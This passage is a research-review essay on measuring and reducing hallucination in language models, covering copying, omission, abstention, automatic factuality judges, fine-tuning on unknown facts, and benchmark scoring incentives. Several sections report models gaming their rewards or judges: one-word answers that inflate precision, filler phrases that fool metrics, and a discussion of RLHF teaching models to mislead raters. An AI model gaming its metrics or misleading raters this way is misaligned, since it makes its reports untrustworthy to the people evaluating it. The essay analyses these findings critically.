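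Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the earlier methods improved mostly by copying more. Their Gigaword figures support this less clearly than the failed test suggests. Loss truncation raised coverage by 3.4 points, which accounts for only about 0.6 points of faithfulness on that stretch of the curve. Most of its gain came from moving closer to the curve, since the ordinary model was well below it. With 200 articles, each score also has a margin of error of three to five points, so none of the differences in the last column is reliable. The 17-point rise between the first and last controls is much stronger evidence that copying affects accuracy.

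The selector takes one summary from each of the four control models and picks the least copied one that a classifier accepts as faithful. When human verdicts replaced the classifier, 98% of judgements were favourable at a coverage of 64%. The 98% is optimistic because the same verdicts were used to select and score the summaries, but it shows that at least one of the four models usually produced a faithful summary without heavy copying.

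### Leaving things out

As with the InstructGPT figures, the share of outputs with at least one error depends on their length. If each of n claims has an independent chance p of being wrong, that share is:

```
share of outputs with an error = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

With a 5% error rate per claim, 23% of five-claim summaries contain an error, compared with 10% of two-claim summaries. If both summaries had five claims, a fall from 23% to 10% would mean that the rate per claim had dropped from 5% to about 2%. (Errors often cluster in the same outputs, which makes the effect of length smaller.)

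Reporting errors per claim does not remove the problem, because a model can drop the claims it is most likely to get wrong. Suppose four of the five claims have a 2% chance of error and the fifth, perhaps a date, has a 17% chance. The average is again 5%. If the model leaves out the date, the average falls to 2%, though it is no better at dates than before.

F1@K is one way to measure the loss. If S of an answer's T claims are supported, precision is S/T and recall is S/K, capped at 1, where K is the number of claims a full answer should contain. F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. The last column below uses K = 5 and the expected number of supported claims.

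| Summary | Error rate per claim | Summaries with an error | F1@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five claims | 5% | 23% | 0.95 |
| Two claims, same risk each | 5% | 10% | 0.54 |
| Four claims, risky date left out | 2% | 8% | 0.87 |

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. It compares five recent methods for improving factuality, each used to train the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Software split the answers into claims and checked each against web search results. Before this training, the model's biographies averaged 27.6 claims, 12 of them supported, and its precision was 35.1%. A method called FAITH had the highest precision, 37.4%, but averaged 0.6 claims per biography because the model had learned to give one-word answers. Recall was 0.019 with FAITH, compared with 0.472 before training.

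Precision also depends on how answers that contain no claims are scored. On a set of more general instructions, FAITH's precision was 10.1% when these answers counted as zero, but would have been 78.1% if they had been excluded.

F1@K has the opposite weakness, because a model can raise it by adding true statements that the user didn't ask for. Amatya and colleagues found such filler in 36% to 46% of the biographies from each method that produced long answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), models trained without a reward for relevance won 43.5% or 36.9% of comparisons with the original model, depending on the reward used, partly because the facts they added were less relevant. A model trained with a relevance reward won 54.4%, and its precision still rose by 23.1 points.

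### Declining to answer

GopherCite's answers looked better when it declined the questions on which its own best answer scored badly. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, use three scores that make this kind of change visible:

```
response ratio        share of prompts that the model answers
hallucination score   average share of unsupported claims, over answered prompts
utility               average share of supported claims, over all prompts,
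                      counting a declined prompt as 0
```

When asked for biographies, Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters had a lower hallucination score than the 13-billion version (0.34 against 0.51). But the larger model answered only 65% of the prompts, while the smaller one answered all of them and so had the higher utility (0.49 against 0.43). On prompts that a model ought to decline, utility is the share it declines.

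These scores don't even establish that the larger model is more accurate on the people it wrote about. If the smaller model's biographies of the other 35% were entirely wrong, its score on the shared 65% would be (0.51 − 0.35) / 0.65, or about 0.25. That assumption is extreme, but a model that declines questions usually declines the harder ones. A fair comparison needs both models' error rates on the same questions.

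Amatya and colleagues also tested their models on 1,000 short factual questions. The counts below, for the untrained model and three of the methods, are calculated from their published rates.

| Model | Declined | Correct | Wrong | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 812 | 34 | 154 | 18.1% |
| FLAME | 851 | 32 | 117 | 21.5% |
| FactGRPO | 414 | 52 | 534 | 8.9% |
| FAITH | 0 | 49 | 951 | 4.9% |

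FLAME looks better in the last column, though it answered two fewer questions correctly. Declining 39 attempted questions at random would have removed about seven correct answers, so FLAME may have become slightly better at choosing what to decline, but the counts are too small to tell. FactGRPO gave the most correct answers, but also more than three times as many wrong ones as the untrained model. Reporting only the number correct would make FactGRPO look best, and reporting only accuracy on attempted questions would favour FLAME.

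### How well automatic metrics match people

Researchers increasingly use trained models to measure faithfulness, so a reported reduction in fabrication is only as reliable as the model that measured it. *TRUE* (2022) tested 12 metrics on 11 datasets that people had labelled for consistency with a source. Each metric's score is the chance that it ranks a random consistent text above a random inconsistent one, so guessing gives 50%. An entailment model did best, with an average of 81.5%. Averaging its scores with those of two other metrics, a second entailment method and one that compares answers to questions, raised this to 86.0%. All three did worse on sources longer than 200 tokens and missed small errors in otherwise correct text.

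Some of the metrics' apparent mistakes were errors in the human labels. Among 80 texts that all three metrics appeared to misclassify, the researchers found 35 with wrong human labels, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100 texts.

A newer benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, uses balanced accuracy, as Goyal and Durrett did for their detector. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report that their company's system averaged 79.5% on the benchmark's 29,320 claims, level with the best published result. Its scores ranged from 60% on experts' questions to 91% on statements from models' reasoning. These figures are not comparable with those from *TRUE* because both the measure and the data differ.

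Balanced accuracy also doesn't show how a metric distorts a measured error rate. Two commercial checkers in Hobbs and Hinson's tests accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. The rate that such a checker reports is:

```
measured rate = true rate × share of errors caught
              + (1 − true rate) × share of supported claims wrongly flagged
```

| Generator | True error rate | Errors caught | Supported claims flagged | Measured rate |
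|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 67% | 11% | 16.6% |
| Half as many errors | 5% | 67% | 11% | 13.8% |
| Same errors, more copying | 10% | 50% | 8% | 12.2% |

Halving the true rate lowers the measured rate by only a sixth. Copying more, with no change in the true rate, lowers it further. The 8% in the last row is invented, but Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, give reasons to expect this pattern. In summaries and long answers, the five metrics they tested caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared many word pairs with the source. The metrics also rejected supported claims more often when the claims were heavily paraphrased.

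A metric's bias distorts comparisons between models mainly when it varies from one model to another. On one news dataset, GPT-4 Turbo overestimated the room for improvement by 7.3 points for small models and 0.8 points for large ones, so replacing a small model with a large one would appear to reduce errors by more than it did. Metrics with the same balanced accuracy can also err in opposite directions. On summaries of interviews, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the room for improvement by 12.3 points, and a smaller checker overestimated it by 11.2.

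Using a newer language model as the judge helps, but its judgements still often differ from people's. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), the best of the tested judges disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of summary sentences, depending on the dataset, and the weakest on up to 29%. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) found that language models' accuracy ratings had a rank correlation with human ratings of only 0.22 on government reports and −0.35 on scientific papers. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), when experts and a language model disagreed about citations, 85% of the disagreements were cases where the model accepted a claim as fully supported and the experts did not.

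### When the metric is also the reward

In the Sudoku experiments, the generator learned to exploit its judge's blind spots. Simple edits can also exploit weaknesses in automatic metrics. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) added phrases with no factual content, such as "the document discusses", to existing summaries. Several metrics' scores rose by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as when people corrected real errors. In a hand-picked example, one metric's score for a statement about the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76 after the researchers added a sentence asserting that the summary matched the document.

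GPT-4o-mini, prompted to act as a judge, was much harder to fool in this way, but it sometimes relied on what it had learned in training instead of the source. When a source contradicted well-known facts, the judge scored the true but unsupported summary above the supported one in 3.1% of cases. When the source was accurate, it made the corresponding mistake in 0.2% of cases. A generator trained against such a judge could learn to add facts that the judge learned in training, even if the source doesn't support them.

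These changes would count as improvements if the generator were tested with the same metric used in training. A second metric helps only if its weaknesses differ, and both may give higher scores to copied words. Human checks are safer, and in the study by Roit and colleagues they confirmed most of the gain in the judge's scores.

Amatya and colleagues compared five methods on common tests and found none substantially better than the untrained model, which is a reason for caution about gains measured only under each method's own conditions. FLAME's own reward scored the untrained model's answers higher than FLAME's. For methods that wrote long answers, using the subject's Wikipedia page as evidence instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points, more than the difference between those methods.

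But this does not show that the methods cannot work. Amatya and colleagues used one small model, trained it once with each method and gave FactGRPO a tenth of its published training. Their main metric was also sometimes too strict. In a check of 300 claims, among those where both human annotators agreed, 97% of the metric's acceptances were correct but only 65% of its rejections were. The scores may therefore miss some real improvements.

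### When copying or declining is right

Copying is a reasonable choice when the exact wording matters, as it does for a drug dose or a contract term. A copied passage is also quicker to check against its source. In the Gigaword study, the control that copied most was also the most faithful, with 89% of judgements in its favour compared with 83% for ordinary training. Copying becomes a problem when the result is presented as a better ability to rephrase, or when such a model is used where readers need scattered information brought together.

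Declining can be the only correct response. In one test, Ravichander and colleagues asked models about meetings between historical figures whose lives did not overlap, such as a supposedly famous one between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. GPT-4 declined to answer or denied the meeting every time, while a Mistral model with seven billion parameters responded as if 68% of the meetings had happened.

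For questions that do have answers, the right amount of declining depends on the cost of an error. KnowRL, another of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues tested, gives a reward of 2 for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. With a chance q of being correct, answering is worth it when:

```
2q − (1 − q) > 1,     so q > 2/3
```

If the penalty for a wrong answer were 5 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 6/7, or about 86%. Penalising errors more heavily can also reverse the comparison of the two Llama models. Over all prompts, the average share of unsupported claims was 0.22 for the larger model (0.65 × 0.34) and 0.51 for the smaller one. If an unsupported claim does more than about a fifth as much harm as a supported claim does good, the larger model is preferable despite its lower utility. This calculation assumes biographies of similar length, but it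 shows why utility alone cannot determine how often a model should answer.

### Checking a claimed reduction

- Does the rate count errors per claim or per output, and how many claims does an output contain before and after training?
- How much of the wording comes from the source, and does the method beat a baseline that copies as much?
- How many supported and relevant claims remain, and which important points are missing?
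- Out of all questions, how many did each model answer correctly, answer wrongly and decline? How do the models compare on the questions that both answered?
- Did people check outputs from both models without knowing which was which, or did the judge that filtered or rewarded the training also grade the result?
- Is the gain larger than the sampling error and larger than the change from using another judge or evidence source?

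## Why human approval is weaker when a model answers from memory

A rater who reads "Zac Goldsmith will stand for mayor of London in 2016" next to the news story can quickly see that the story gives no year. If a model writes the same sentence in closed-book answering, with no source text, the rater has to know when the election took place or look it up. The developer also has no source text to show which details a training answer can safely include, and nobody can read a model's parameters to find out which facts it has learned.

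John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, discussed both problems in a talk in April 2023. According to The Decoder, he said that raters do not always have the information they need to verify a statement, so RLHF rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right". Long answers are especially hard to rate because they mix true and false statements, and 100 lines of code may contain a single error. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers, who could search the web but had little time, missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers.

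Some researchers go further and claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead their raters. *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, a critique on LessWrong, reports bugs that made the training setup unrealistic in the study behind this claim, and concludes that the study shows only what a faulty version of RLHF might do. Even if the critique is right, raters cannot penalise errors they do not notice.

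### Demonstrations that do not match the model's memory

Schulman's other argument concerns supervised fine-tuning. He describes a pretrained model as containing a kind of network of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it what to do with them. Suppose one training example pairs a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "sci-fi", and another pairs a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer *Solo*. Both answers are correct. If the model already contains the fact about the genre, the first example teaches it to state that fact. If the spin-off was not in the pretraining text, the model has nothing to base the answer on, and the second example teaches it to produce a plausible title anyway.

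The reverse can also happen, when a training answer is "I don't know" although the model has the fact.

| | Training answer gives the fact | Training answer is "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the fact | Learns to state what it knows | Learns to withhold what it knows |
| Model lacks the fact | Learns to guess | Learns to abstain |

Neither the people who write demonstrations nor another model can tell which row applies. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would fabricate more, because it has fewer facts of its own to support those answers. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, adds that such a model may copy ChatGPT's refusals on questions it could have answered.

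This is much the same fault as a reference summary that includes "2016" when the article does not, except that here the information is missing from the model's memory. Annotators could find the unsupported year by reading the article, but they cannot read the model's memory. Goldberg therefore limits the argument to questions that a model answers from its own knowledge. It does not cover summarising a supplied text, where the information is in the input, or writing a story, where the model is meant to invent.

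Reinforcement learning should help because the model generates its own answers and is scored on them. Most invented answers are wrong, so if they score badly, the model learns over time to rely on stored knowledge or to abstain. Goldberg concludes that truthful answers from memory require reinforcement learning, which he defines broadly as any training on scores for the model's own answers. But the scorer must be able to recognise a wrong answer, and raters without a source often can't. Goldberg suggests having people write reference answers and using a trained model to check whether the generator's answer means the same thing. This works best for questions with one short answer.

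Reinforcement learning also can't reward a model for writing "I don't know" if the model never writes it, so Goldberg suggests first training the model on supervised examples of that answer. Schulman likewise proposed starting with demonstrations in which the model expresses uncertainty, questions a premise or admits a mistake, then using reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

### Training on facts the model lacks

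To test the argument, researchers must first find out which facts a model has. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) did this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by asking PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google language model, each question many times before fine-tuning it. They used questions based on facts in the Wikidata database and asked each one with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples. For every prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question.

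| Category | How the model answered before fine-tuning | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer right with every prompt | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer right with some prompts | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Right only in some random samples | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
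| Unknown | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. In one set of runs, each training set contained a single category. The second column gives accuracy when training stopped at the point where the model did best on separate development questions, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data. The last two columns give results after 50 passes, when the model had memorised every training answer.

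| Facts in the training set | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known test questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

After memorising a set of unknown facts during fine-tuning, the model got 44% of the highly known questions wrong. Before fine-tuning, it had answered this kind of question correctly with every prompt. The best training set consisted of facts the model could only sometimes recall, rather than the facts it knew best. Training on these facts made it better at recalling others of that kind, with no noticeable loss on the easiest ones.

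The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Early in training it had picked up most of the known answers and few of the unknown ones, and at that stage removing the unknown examples made almost no difference. The harm came later. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the results from all their mixed training sets:

```
accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples learned / all examples)
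                − 8.3 · (unknown examples learned / all examples)
```

When half the training examples are known and half are unknown, the formula gives 40.6% if the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% if it has learned both halves. The measured scores were a little higher but fell by about the same amount, from 43.0% after early stopping to 38.8% after 50 passes.

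This supports Schulman's warning but changes the resulting advice. Goldberg had assumed that memorising an unknown answer was harmless and that the danger lay in generalising from it. In this experiment, accuracy on other questions fell as the model memorised unknown answers. A developer can avoid most of the damage by stopping training early or filtering out the unknown examples. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta also kept the fine-tuning examples for its Llama 3 models in line with what the models had learned in pretraining.

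#### Guessing or forgetting

It is less clear that the model had learned a habit of guessing. Learning unknown answers to questions like "Where is this place?" also made it worse at kinds of question that were absent from the training set, such as "Who founded this company?", although the effect was less than half as large (a coefficient of −3.0 compared with −8.3). Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned to give answers without a basis in its knowledge.

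But the model had to answer every question both before and after the harm appeared, so it was guessing at unknown facts in both cases. The experiment measures a loss of correct answers, which memorising new facts could cause by disturbing old ones. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) includes an equation for forgetting, which fits this explanation. However, Gekhman and colleagues cite work by Katie Kang's group, who found that fine-tuned models' responses to unfamiliar questions resemble the training answers for unfamiliar examples. That is direct evidence of a learned habit, so both effects may contribute.

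#### Teaching the model to abstain

In a further test, Gekhman and colleagues kept the half-and-half training set but replaced the answer to every unknown question with "I don't know". The table shows their results, converted into shares of all test questions.

| Training answers for unknown facts | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact, stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know", stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
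| The fact, 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know", 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With early stopping, wrong answers fell by 35 in every 100 questions and correct ones by about 7. Declining questions at random would have lost about 18 correct answers, so the model had learned something about which questions it could answer. The supervised loss was enough to teach this without reinforcement learning. For short questions, repeated sampling gave a usable estimate of which ones the model could answer, although Goldberg had argued that supervised training could not teach abstention because nobody knows which questions a model can answer.

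The 7 lost answers were to questions the model could answer but now declined, although no training example had shown it declining such a question. The experiment therefore didn't test what happens when demonstrators decline questions the model can answer, which would presumably lose more answers. The method also takes a lot of computation. The researchers generated more than 15 million answers to classify the questions, and another model would need its own labels because it can answer different questions. They tested only one model, on short questions, and someone adapting the method to biographies would first have to decide how to classify a whole biography as known or unknown.

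### Longer answers and preference training

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) scored biographies with FActScore, a program that splits an answer into claims and calculates what percentage are correct. In a pilot study, they trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on biographies of 500 people and tested it on 183. The untuned model scored 39.1 on its own and 55.4 when it could retrieve documents, so its retrieval-based biographies looked like the better training material.

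Fine-tuning on biographies written with retrieval produced a FActScore of 35.7, compared with 37.9 after fine-tuning on biographies that the model had written from memory. The gap widened when the researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a generator on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. When the better answer came from the model with retrieval and the worse one from the model without, the score fell to 23.5, and the average biography contained 34.9 wrong claims. When both answers came from the model's memory and the one with the higher FActScore was treated as better, the score rose to 41.6.

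Every retrieval-based answer may have been more accurate than the one it was paired with, yet the training made the model less accurate. The preferred biographies contained details that the model could not produce from memory, so it could imitate their detailed style but not their accuracy. Even a perfectly informed human preference can therefore be a bad training signal if the preferred answer contains facts that the generator lacks.

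Lin and colleagues then trained the 70-billion-parameter version to follow general instructions. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers, then used DPO to make it more helpful. The table gives the average number of claims per biography.

| Training | Correct claims | Wrong claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with examples in the prompt | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1 |
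| Human-written answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7 |
| Human-written answers, then preferences for helpfulness | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3 |
| FLAME, supervised step only | 19.9 | 19.5 | 49.5 |
| FLAME, both steps | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9 |

Both ordinary training steps lowered the score, but they also increased the number of correct claims. Training on human-written answers added 5.8 correct claims and 13.3 wrong ones, and training on preferences added another 3.5 correct and 8.2 wrong. In each step, only about 30% of the net additional claims were correct. The scores may therefore have fallen mostly because the model added details it was less likely to get right, rather than because it became less reliable about the facts it would have given anyway.

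These figures are often relevant to RLHF, but the preference results are not evidence about human raters, because Lin and colleagues used the fine-tuned model itself to judge which answers were more helpful. Its preference for long, detailed answers resembles what other researchers have seen in human raters. The effect also varied with the task. On a broader set of factual instructions, the same preference training raised FActScore from 38.6 to 41.6, but the number of wrong claims per answer still rose from 29.0 to 34.6.

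#### How FLAME changes the two steps

FLAME first has the model classify each instruction as factual or not. A request for a short history of coffee is factual, while one for a story about a pig on the moon is not. For factual instructions, FLAME fine-tunes on the pretrained model's own answers, written with a few human answers in the prompt to show the format. For the rest, it fine-tunes on the human answers. The preference step adds a second reward from a program that retrieves documents and calculates what share of the claims in an answer is correct.

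Compared with ordinary training, FLAME's full method produced slightly more correct claims and 6.5 fewer wrong ones per biography. It also won 51.2% of comparisons on general instructions, judged by a language model, so by that measure it was no less helpful. In one example, the ordinary preference-trained model wrote a detailed biography of the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew with many errors, while the FLAME model wrote a shorter one. Even so, FLAME's final model made more than twice as many wrong claims as the pretrained one. Its benefit may also depend on the model, since FLAME did not substantially improve on an untrained Llama model in later tests by Amatya and colleagues.

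### Scoring that rewards guessing

Even if models can estimate what they know, they still guess often. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations originate in pretraining and persist because of how models are usually scored.

The pretraining part concerns facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. Imagine using a model as a classifier that sorts statements into valid and invalid, according to whether it gives them a high or a low probability. Half of the test statements are valid and half are random errors. Kalai and colleagues prove a relation between the classifier's mistakes and the model's own:

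```
share of outputs with an error  ≥  2 · (share of statements misclassified)  −  (valid / invalid)  −  δ
```

The fraction compares the number of valid statements with the number of invalid ones. For birthdays it is small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how poorly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep it small. For birthdays that never appeared in the training text, the classifier can only guess, so it misclassifies half the statements, and the formula then puts the error rate close to 100%.

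The researchers estimate how many facts a model has missed from the share that appear exactly once in the training data, an old statistical method for estimating unseen cases. If 20% of the birthday facts appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if every statement in the training text is true, so cleaner data would not prevent these errors.

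The result doesn't make fabrication inevitable. A program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know" never fabricates, but it is not calibrated in the sense of the formula. Later training could move a model in that direction, but does so only partly. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to benchmarks, most of which give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth might score it below an answer with fabricated content.

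#### When answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. A model that is right with probability q should answer under the following condition.

```
expected score for answering  =  q − c · (1 − q)
answering pays when              q − c · (1 − q) > 0,     so q > c / (1 + c)
```

The threshold is 1/2 when c = 1, 3/4 when c = 3, and 9/10 when c = 9. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) KnowRL's reward corresponds to c = 2.

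The penalty can reverse a ranking. The table applies it to Gekhman and colleagues' two early-stopped models, one trained to state every fact and the other trained to say "I don't know" for unknown facts.

| Penalty c | Confidence needed to answer | Model that always answers, points per 100 questions | Model that can abstain, points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 43.0 | 36.3 |
| 1 | 50% | −14.0 | 13.9 |
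| 3 | 75% | −128.0 | −30.9 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, the model that always answers scores higher, although 57% of its answers are wrong. A penalty of about 0.2 is enough to put the abstaining model ahead. At a penalty of c = 3, both score lower than a program that declines every question, because even the abstaining model is right on only 61.8% of the questions it answers.

A penalty only works on errors that someone notices, which brings the problem back to human raters. Suppose raters catch a share d of the wrong answers and give the rest full marks. The threshold becomes:

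```
q > 1 − 1 / ( d · (1 + c) )
```

If a caught error loses three times as much as a correct answer gains (c = 3), and raters catch every error, a model should answer only when it is at least 75% confident. The threshold falls to 50% if raters catch half the errors, and to 17% if they catch 30%. If they catch 25% or fewer, the model should always guess. Raters can also discourage abstaining by penalising refusals more heavily than factual errors, as those in Hosking and colleagues' study did. A reward model trained on those preferences would score a wrong guess above a refusal, even when raters had recognised the error.

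#### The proposed change and its weak points

Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to state the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions, for example by telling a model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident. One model can adjust to each stated penalty, but if the penalty is hidden, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be, and no imperfect model can be best for every penalty. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) develop the idea, call such tests "open rubric" evaluations, and suggest making open-rubric versions of the benchmarks that leaderboards already use.

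The argument shows what a model optimised for these scores should do, but it doesn't measure how much the scores affect real models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the 2025 paper, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They affect models indirectly, because developers choose training methods and decide which models to release partly by benchmark results. A direct test would train the same model twice, with and without a penalty for wrong answers, and compare how often each version fabricates outside the benchmark. The 2025 paper reports no such experiment.

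A stated threshold is also of little use if a model's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart of GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities matched how often it was right before reinforcement learning, but matched less well afterwards. So the training step meant to teach a model when to abstain may damage the confidence estimate it needs to do so. Open-ended questions add a further problem because a model can do more than answer or abstain. In a biography, for example, it can leave out a date, hedge or ask what the user wants to know.

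### What rewards for abstention and verified claims cost

Newer training methods build these incentives into the reward. KnowRL rewards abstention. FactGRPO and the method in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reward claims that a program can verify, which avoids relying on raters who approve what sounds right.

Rewarding a model for abstaining also leads it to withhold answers it knows. Gekhman and colleagues' model lost 7 correct answers per 100 this way. Goldberg had warned of this problem and considered it open. He proposed a very high reward for a correct answer, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strong penalty for a wrong answer, but added that this was hard to get right. One reason is that the right penalty depends on how much harm an error does. Kalai and colleagues consider penalties based on real harm impractical for general benchmarks, so they would accept an arbitrary penalty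 as long as the instructions state it.

Rewards for verified claims have the opposite fault if they do too little to discourage wrong answers. On Amatya and colleagues' short factual questions, FactGRPO gave more correct answers than the untrained model, but subtracting only 0.05 points per error would cancel that lead. When the checker fails to find evidence for a true statement, these rewards can also teach the model to avoid facts it has already learned, just as a demonstration of declining to state them would.

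A search tool gives the model a source to draw on again, but it doesn't give the model an incentive to abstain. If the search finds nothing useful and the reward still favours an answer, guessing remains the best strategy, as Kalai and colleagues point out. Search also does little to prevent errors such as miscounting the letters in a word.

### Fabrication rates in 2026

Strong recent models still fabricate often on hard questions. *HalluHard* (2026) tests them in 950 multi-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. It counts a claim as a hallucination if either its reference or the content that the reference should support fails a check. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of more than 30% with web search and about 60% without. The rate also depended on the model's capacity, how much it reasoned, the kind of question and how far the conversation had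 progressed, since an early mistake can carry over into later replies.

The benchmark is meant to be hard, so these figures are not estimates for everyday use. Access to sources through web search roughly halved the rate for Opus 4.5, and most of the training that people apply to a model is the same with or without a search tool.

Live in the Future reports how a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the company Artificial Analysis. The model answered 57% of the questions correctly, the highest score until then, but had a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model either got wrong or declined to answer. If the rate was close to 90%, the model answered about 38% of all questions wrongly and declined only about 5%. Under the threshold rule, it behaved as if the penalty for errors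 were very small. Live in the Future calls the outcome structurally inevitable, which overstates the theory, since Kalai and colleagues claim inevitability only for pretrained models.

The results of the two benchmarks can't be combined into a trend because they measure different things. *HalluHard* checks claims in long conversations, while AA-Omniscience measures the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly. A model could lower that share just by declining more questions.

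These rates also don't show whether human approval, or any other method, reduced fabrication. Developers train commercial models with pretraining, supervised examples and several kinds of reward, often add tools, and change many of these at once. A fabrication rate of 60% would be a success for a training method if the same model had reached 80% without it, but a failure if it had reached 50%. The InstructGPT figures were informative because OpenAI published results from before and after reinforcement learning, and the results moved in opposite directions depending on whether the model had a source text. To judge a method used in a current model, researchers would need a similar comparison that changed only that training step and kept the starting model, questions and tools the same.
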